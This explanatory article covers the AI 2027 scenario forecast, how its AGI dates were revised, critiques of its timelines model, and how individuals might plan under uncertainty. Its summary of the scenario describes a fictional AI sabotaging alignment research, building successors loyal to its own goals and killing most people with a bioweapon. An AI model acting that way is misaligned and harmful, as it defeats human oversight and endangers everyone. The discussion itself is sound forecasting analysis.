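# AI 2027 and how individuals should plan if AGI may arrive soon

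## What did AI 2027 forecast, and how close has it come?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which artificial intelligence overtakes people at all mental work before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it online in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. It was widely read, and some readers changed their careers or personal plans because of it. The forecast was less definite than the title suggests, and the authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later.

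Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as people can. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of when AGI or some other milestone will arrive, ideally given as a spread of probabilities over years. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" more strictly, to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

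Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It got many things wrong but anticipated several developments, including models that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* cites that record as one reason to take the newer scenario seriously. Lifland, who worked on the timelines forecasts, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. Dean, then a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

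### The story

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents", AI assistants that can order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet, but unreliably. Coding agents are starting to change programmers' work. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. This figure excludes gains from more computing power, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress.

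AI 2027 forecasts that China's leadership will begin to merge the country's AI research into a single national effort in mid-2026. It also forecasts that by the end of that year, AI will have thrown the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil and 10,000 people will have protested against AI in Washington.

In January 2027, a model named Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it. In March its successor, Agent-3, becomes what AI 2027 calls a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become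 the bottleneck. But better AI does better research, which produces better AI, and within about a year of automating coding OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

By then the company's staff have found signs that the AI is sabotaging research into alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to continue. In the "race" ending, they carry on, and the AI designs successors loyal to its own goals. Robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

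That second ending depends on a lot of luck. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team had tried to write a happy ending in which a few months' delay was not enough to solve alignment, but could not find one with believable geopolitics. The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, centres on an international deal to slow AI development.

### What the year in the title meant

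AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecast for 2025 and 2026 than for later years. The forecast for those two years mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, the effects of AI on AI research dominate, and AI 2027 says progress from an AI that is a capable research engineer to one better than everyone at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

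AI 2027 took the year in its title from the mode of its forecast, the single most likely year, not the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The median can be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other half over later decades and "never". The mode is 2027, but the yearly chances don't add up to 50% until 2030, which is the median.

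All the forecasters placed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. But when AI 2027 was published in April 2025, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought it more likely than not that AGI would exist by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030. The two versions of the group's model had given 2027 and 2028, but he added time in case the model was flawed or left something out.

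Many readers understandably missed that 2027 was the team's most likely year (the mode) and that their medians were later. The title gives a year, the story is dated by month, and the website calls the scenario the authors' "best guess". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the work began in 2024. It moved later before publication, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. Alexander acknowledged the gap at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". The team added a note to the foreword explaining the difference only in November 2025, seven months later.

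### How the dates moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their median forecasts for AGI later during 2025. Lifland moved his in July, after the group corrected its timelines model and an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR suggested that AI tools were slowing programmers down. The physicist who blogs as titotal had criticised the timelines model in June. Lifland moved his median again in November, based on early results from a new model. Kokotajlo wrote that month that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

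Newspapers reported this change as a retreat from a confident prophecy. The *Guardian* ran a headline about a leading expert delaying the "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project pointed out that several such articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median, and that some mistook the default display on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode prominently.

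By then the group had also replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. The term means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. An automated coder is expected before AGI, so the forecast dates for the two don't form a single series.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
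|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group expected, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of what full coding automation would require.

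In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They did so with somewhat more confidence because they had added two methods of forecasting when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. They also made explicit what had been ambiguous before, that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore expect later dates than theirs.

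### How reality compared with the story

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The components varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had the best model at 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%.
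- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, though the authors doubted that anyone had carried out a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
- The speed-up of AI research by AI was well behind. The authors had come to believe that they had overestimated it at the start, so that their estimate for the end of 2025 was about where they had originally placed the beginning of the year.

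One result depended heavily on which forecast curve was used for comparison. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Time horizons at 80% success were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

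By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. They had more data, but they had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench forecast had clearly missed. Dropping them may partly explain the rise. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

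They thought the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 less so. As far as they could tell, China had not consolidated its AI projects or given overriding priority to acquiring computing power. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet keep out organised cybercriminals and disgruntled insiders, as OpenBrain can by this point in the story, because neither was secure against current AI agents. Their largest error concerned how much importance the public attaches to AI. The survey they had chosen to track this showed no change, though they suspected it was a poor measure.

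The authors graded their own forecasts, choosing the metrics, the weights and how to read ambiguous passages. In February they could have reported 75% or 84% by averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. They led with the lower number, which is evidence of good faith, but the gap also shows how much the result depends on method. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check written in autumn 2025, also found progress slower than predicted. Essentially everything the scenario had timed for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six, or about 83% of the predicted pace, though these were the easiest predictions to get right.

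### The reversal of November 2026

How much AI speeds up AI research had been the measure furthest behind the forecast, but it then jumped ahead. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance caused around 80% of the acceleration.

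Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The post's individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

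This is a large change to base mainly on one investigation of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

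Informed readers disagree about it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

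Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, gave the most detailed dissent in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argued that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the gain. He also doubted the staff's own reports of working up to 12 times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He objected to the last step of the forecast as well, because evidence that AI is automating AI research does not show that the resulting AI will soon match top experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect. METR's report has little bearing on that step, so the forecast for AGI has weaker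 support than the one for automated research.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, publicly available models are rapidly improving at the skills AI research requires and are becoming harder to measure. AI cannot yet build its own successors without people, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it may be able to soon. Anthropic has postponed its next big training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

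## Was the model behind the dates sound?

The timelines model published with AI 2027 was not very sound. It contained a bug that moved its central forecast about nine months earlier. Its dates also depended heavily on two guesses: the shape of the growth curve, and how capable an AI has to be to count as a superhuman coder. The model showed that 2027 was possible under certain assumptions, but it gave little reason to accept them. These flaws don't make the date wrong, and the evidence of late 2026 makes an early date look more plausible than it did when the critics wrote.

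### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extends METR's graph of time horizons, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that such a line is a good starting point for a forecast.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic started from that figure and assumed it would double every 4.5 months. METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019–2025 but only 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the shorter estimate rested on few data points. They also had to estimate the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 250 hours, or a month and a half of working time, while Lifland chose about 20,000 hours, or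 ten working years, because real work is harder than METR's tasks.

The remaining choice is the shape of the curve. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months. For superexponential growth, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down.

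| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| About 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the threshold eightyfold adds 28 months on the exponential curve but less than 8 on the superexponential one, because the superexponential curve becomes infinite on a fixed date. Its doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + …, which sums to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The number of doublings after t months is log(1 − t/45) / log(0.9), which becomes infinite as t reaches 45. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that began at one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes.

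The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems in-house than they have released.

The last part of the model is the speedup from AI doing AI research. In Lifland's settings, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrives. Computing power, the other half of progress, doesn't speed up. The curves alone would put Lifland's superhuman coder in 2028 or 2031. With the speedups, the dates were January 2027 and September 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland's median was August 2027 across thousands of simulations, which drew values from a range around each guess.

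### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. The forecaster first estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human would score, on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The forecaster then extends the time horizon to tasks that take a few weeks, a shorter extension than in the first method. Finally, the forecaster estimates how many months AI would need to master each thing the benchmark leaves out: large codebases, work without automatic feedback, several projects at once, the specialised skills of a leading AI company, cost and speed, and anything nobody has thought of.

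Lifland's median estimates for those six gaps add up to 24.5 months. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch used the same method, and their medians add up to about 62 months. Their median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch called the method clever and agreed that 2027 was conceivable. People who accepted the same method disagreed by up to five years because the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

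*Comments on AI 2027* argues that there is a historical reason to doubt this kind of forecast, because people are bad at listing what a task requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply on the same page argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepts the precedent as a warning.

### titotal's objections and the authors' replies

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code and objected to the model's structure as well as its numbers. Lifland replied within hours. A much longer answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December.

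titotal found almost nothing to support the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the recent acceleration in METR's data, but many other curves would fit that acceleration, and it might be a one-off. They had also suggested that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They further argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way, because if older models waited longer for release, progress has been slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped that argument. They had also treated the 10% shrinkage as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

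In December, the authors said they should have given superexponential growth more weight. They argued that because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks repeatedly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires those skills should quickly become able to do the longest tasks.

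This is a decent argument that the curve bends upwards eventually. The forecast depends on the stronger claim that it bends before AI becomes a superhuman coder. Lifland tested the curve against his own sense of how hard coding projects are, and concluded that it accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that an AI able to do ten-year tasks reliably would already be superhuman, so its horizon need not be infinite. Kokotajlo answered that a plain exponential with a lower threshold was also reasonable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* supports infinite horizons statistically, but only if one compares AI with people at each task length. It acknowledges that METR's own measure, which holds the success rate fixed, probably grows exponentially.

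The authors answered the objection that the starting point makes no difference by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since a weaker AI would be further back on the same curve. That is a fair way to use the curve, but it means the forecast depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, both of which are hard to measure.

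The "exponential" case also accelerates, because the simulation adds research speedups to every curve. The authors said they had meant "exponential before AI research automation" and edited the text to say so.

titotal ran the speedups backwards in time and found they implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3–30%. The authors traced the mismatch to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set algorithmic progress at √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times normal speed. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part that AI adds, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons well, but the authors admit this was partly luck because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

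The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, assumes a ceiling of about 2.0 and derives a date in 2026 for reaching 1.5. The simulation doesn't use that date. It uses ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic chose, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal added that if the ceiling were fitted to the data, AI would already be close to it and would never reach 1.5. The authors reasonably rejected that fit, because it put the ceiling at 0.5 and reference solutions already score 1.0. They said the curve had informed their ranges and the write-up had listed them (titotal had at first said otherwise, then apologised). But they conceded that the text was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they left it out of the next model.

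AI 2027's website showed a curve of rising time horizons, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later plotted new results against it as weak evidence for the forecast. But the curve hadn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and the curve left out METR's two earliest data points. Lifland had drawn it to illustrate the scenario and ran out of time to replace it. The authors apologised, and later found a bug in the curve as well. They also pointed out that it rose faster during 2025 than the model's central trajectory, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if plotted against the right curve. The mistake therefore didn't exaggerate the evidence, but readers still couldn't compare the results with the actual forecast.

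### Six curves through eleven points

METR's graph had only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, and endorsed none.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
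| Gently accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

According to titotal, the answers range from under a year to never. Some curves fit better than others, and some require a reason for ignoring the older models. But two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit the whole series almost identically, yet by 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other gave infinity. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

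The AI 2027 team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Addressing everything the two raised, along with a few smaller fixes, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. In June, Lifland had given a range of 25–40% for the two revised models. The team still considered 2027 a serious possibility. It also defended adjusting the numbers by intuition, arguing that nobody has enough data to do without it, and called the model the "least bad" available.

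The authors describe corrections of this size as normal in a young field, and they may be right. But a median that moves by more than two years when outsiders check the work is weak evidence for a particular year. A 30% chance is still large, and titotal did not offer a competing probability.

### The December 2025 model

The group replaced both methods in December 2025. The new model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches the automated coder. It allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. It then forecasts how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste.

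With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the old superexponential case. About two of those years came from modelling AI as having a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year each to updated estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments use. Better modelling changed the authors' views more than new evidence did.

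The new model kept the assumption that titotal had attacked most, that doublings speed up over time. When Kokotajlo switched his version to a plain exponential, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. Thomas Kwa found a wider spread in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing only one of the new model's 33 adjustable numbers, the one that sets how doublings speed up or slow down, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

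In January 2026, titotal commented that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year while AI 2027's superexponential prediction had not, and asked for the new model to be validated against real data. Soon afterwards, METR published a larger set of tasks and estimates of faster growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, horizons had doubled about every four months across 2024 and 2025, and every three months in 2025 alone, compared with seven months in METR's original headline figure. An exponential still described the growth, but at a much faster rate than METR's long-run trend. Commenters on the post noticed that horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than those at 50%, and some METR staff suspected that noise was inflating the latest 50% figures.

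A year of data could not have settled whether the growth was exponential or superexponential. If both original curves start at 15 minutes and the research speedups are left out, the exponential gives a time horizon of 95 minutes after 12 months and the superexponential gives 115, a difference well within the measurement error. After 24 months they give about 10 hours and 37 hours, a difference that might be detectable. But long tasks are expensive to build and to test on people, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027.

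### From time horizons to coding uplift

The group has three forecasting methods, and since August 2026 it has given the most weight to the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift at which a company could do without human coders is easier to guess than the time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. Nobody knows that time horizon, and Lifland's estimate of it for the December model was about 125 years.

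Kokotajlo's simple version extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help from AI. He put current uplift at 2x, the automated coder at 20x, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

The result is much less sensitive to the endpoint. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure implied by the group's full model, adds about four months. Starting from 1.2x instead of 2x adds about a year. The doubling time matters more. If it were 10 months, the wait would be three and a half years.

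This answers the complaint that the forecast depended on an arbitrary threshold, and it makes superexponential growth much less important. It does less to fix the lack of hard data. The doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, at 1.25x and then 4x seven months later. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to about three and a half months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, then to five out of deference to colleagues. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate may still be right, but not if they now exaggerate more than they did. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought that was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's later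 investigation of Anthropic used other evidence as well as surveys.

### If not 2027, when?

titotal's critique removes support for a date without supplying a reason to expect another one. Kwa's alternative model is useful here because it avoids the assumptions in dispute. It has 8 adjustable numbers and no time horizons, rules out superexponential growth in capabilities, and never lets AI automate quite all of the work. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, people work 1/(1 − f) times as fast overall, so automating half the tasks doubles their speed and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and filled it with educated guesses. He nevertheless thinks that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately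 slows it.

Critics of the wider story doubt that such models capture what matters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that larger language models will not become reliable reasoners without new ideas. If he is right, a forecast needs to allow for a wait of unknown length for a breakthrough. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and safety-critical industries change slowly. This argument is more about what happens after the superhuman coder arrives than about when it arrives. Coding has been unusually quick to automate, but that doesn't show how fast a hospital or a ministry would adopt AI.

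## Should anyone base life decisions on so uncertain a forecast?

Nobody should plan their life around a single date for AGI, but the forecasts are good enough to count against living as if it were certainly decades away. Most people who argued over AI 2027 accept both points. They disagree about how likely AGI is to arrive early, and about whether any plan works well for both an early and a late arrival.

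### titotal's advice and Ma's reply

titotal had no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but strongly objected to people basing life decisions on them, as some readers of AI 2027 had done. The critique ended by advising people to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they turned out to be wrong. A rival forecast, titotal thought, would probably be shaky too and would encourage overconfidence.

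The advice is less neutral about dates than it sounds. titotal was confident that a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement in AI from better software without more hardware, would not happen. That is one of the main routes to AGI within a few years, so ruling it out lowers a person's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives early.

In *The practical value of flawed models*, Michelle Ma (2025), who works on AI governance, accepted titotal's technical criticism but not the practical conclusion. Ma argued that titotal had criticised the few people who react too much to AI forecasts and ignored the many who hardly react at all. Someone who is extremely uncertain about when AGI will arrive has to allow a real chance that it comes within their lifetime, and doing nothing would leave them unprepared for that.

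Ma also argued that inaction is a bet. Someone who stays in a job because staying is usually sensible is implicitly forecasting that the usual rules will hold. Wrongly waiting might also do more harm than wrongly acting. A person who acts too early may suffer embarrassment or a damaged career, while one who fails to act may be unprepared for mass unemployment or worse. This second argument is weaker than the first because changing career may not protect anyone from mass unemployment, and one person usually has little influence over whether it happens.

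Ma looked up what people had done because of short timelines, and judged that none of it would do irreversible damage if AGI came late. That is true of most career changes, but putting off having children for several years can be irreversible. Ma's list also included both saving more and saving less, so people evidently can't decide what to do from the forecast alone. A choice that someone can recover from may still harm others. A commenter on titotal's critique worried that short forecasts would help people justify a more hostile American policy towards China.

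AI governance was Ma's hardest case for robust planning. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go into state-level policy or ally with the current administration immediately. Someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to build up expertise in industry or a federal institution. A person who does some of each may do badly either way. Economists call this a corner solution, where choosing all of one option is better than any mix. Even rough evidence about dates is then valuable, because there is no safe compromise. Ma conceded that overreacting might do more harm than underreacting in governance, since people who raise a false alarm lose credibility.

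### Which forecast should people use instead?

In the comments on titotal's critique, Ben West asked which less shoddy models he should base his life decisions on. West said that if AI 2027 claimed only that 2027 was plausible, he could understand a critic who found it somewhat less plausible, but not one who told people to stop using such models without naming a better one.

Gregory Lewis answered that people could combine a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and give AI 2027's model very little weight. He thought titotal had shown that the model should not persuade anyone who did not already expect AGI soon.

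Another commenter, JWS, denied that a bad model is better than none. He pointed to the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that Soviet output would overtake America's, and to "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. A person can also decide by common-sense rules, or by doing the calculation and then going with their gut. West replied that he had used "model" loosely, to include intuition, which has no special authority and may turn out better or worse than AI 2027.

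Both examples support JWS's point that a precise-looking model can make people more confident than they should be, but they don't show that people can do without an estimate. In the same thread, Lifland largely agreed with titotal's advice and thought people should mostly avoid actions that would backfire if AGI came late. But he found the advice hard to follow without at least a vague idea of the probabilities.

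*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives the example of law school, which has a high upfront cost that pays off over a whole career. A student might guess that there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving before graduation and decide that this is low enough to enroll. A student who refuses to consider AGI is implicitly assuming that it is far away, and one who avoids all such commitments is implicitly assuming that it may be close. Calling the timeline "extremely uncertain" doesn't settle the decision, because the phrase could describe very different probabilities. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving within five years would be 0.5%. Giving even a little weight to what AI company staff expect makes that chance much higher.

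Lewis's ensemble would not have removed the early dates either. Lifland said his revised model of June 2025 still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 with no superexponential growth apart from the effect of AI on AI research.

### When a compromise is worth choosing

An invented example shows how much depends on the options available. Suppose someone who wants to help make AI safe is choosing between going straight into the work (a "sprint") and doing a PhD first. "Soon" means AGI arrives within five years, and the payoffs are in arbitrary units of good done.

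| Plan | AGI soon | AGI late | Average if 10% chance of soon | If 25% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.75 | 7.2 |
| PhD | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 3.0 |
| Good compromise | 8 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.75 | 6.8 |
| Poor compromise | 5 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.25 | 4.6 |

If p is the chance that AGI comes soon, the sprint is worth 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p on average, and the PhD is worth 6 − 5p. The two values are equal at p = 25%. With only these options, a person who puts the chance at 20% should take the PhD and one who puts it at 30% should sprint, so a small disagreement about the forecast can change the decision.

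The good compromise might be a job in AI safety that the person could later leave for a PhD. It is worth 5 + 3p, which beats the PhD when p is above 12.5% and the sprint when p is below 50%. Two people who put p at 15% and 45% disagree widely about AI, but both should take the job. The poor compromise is worth 4 + p. It beats the PhD only when p is above 33% and the sprint only when p is below 17%, so it is never the best of the three, as in Ma's corner solution.

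The same test applies to Lewis's advice. If three models give 5%, 20% and 50% chances of "soon", their equally weighted average is 25%. If the most aggressive model gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to about 16%. That drop makes the PhD better than the sprint. The good compromise beats both under either weighting, so people who have such an option don't need to decide how much to trust AI 2027.

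People don't need an exact probability either. Anthony DiGiovanni, also commenting on the critique, argued that any single number would be arbitrary and that people should use a range. In his view, if neither of two options is better across the whole range, a person may choose either. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people do better by acting on their best estimate, because a range wide enough to cover every plausible belief would run from almost 0 to almost 1 and rule out nothing. DiGiovanni said that ranges don't have to be that wide. In the example, neither the sprint nor the PhD is better across the whole range of 15–45%, but the good compromise is better than both at every probability in that range.

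One cautious reading of titotal's advice leads to a worse decision. Someone who had no good compromise and wanted the best worst case would choose the poor compromise, because its outcome is never worth less than 4. They would give up expected value at every possible probability for that protection. This can be reasonable for someone who could not recover from a bad outcome, but it is a choice about how much risk to accept, not a consequence of uncertainty about AI.

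### The case for broad timelines

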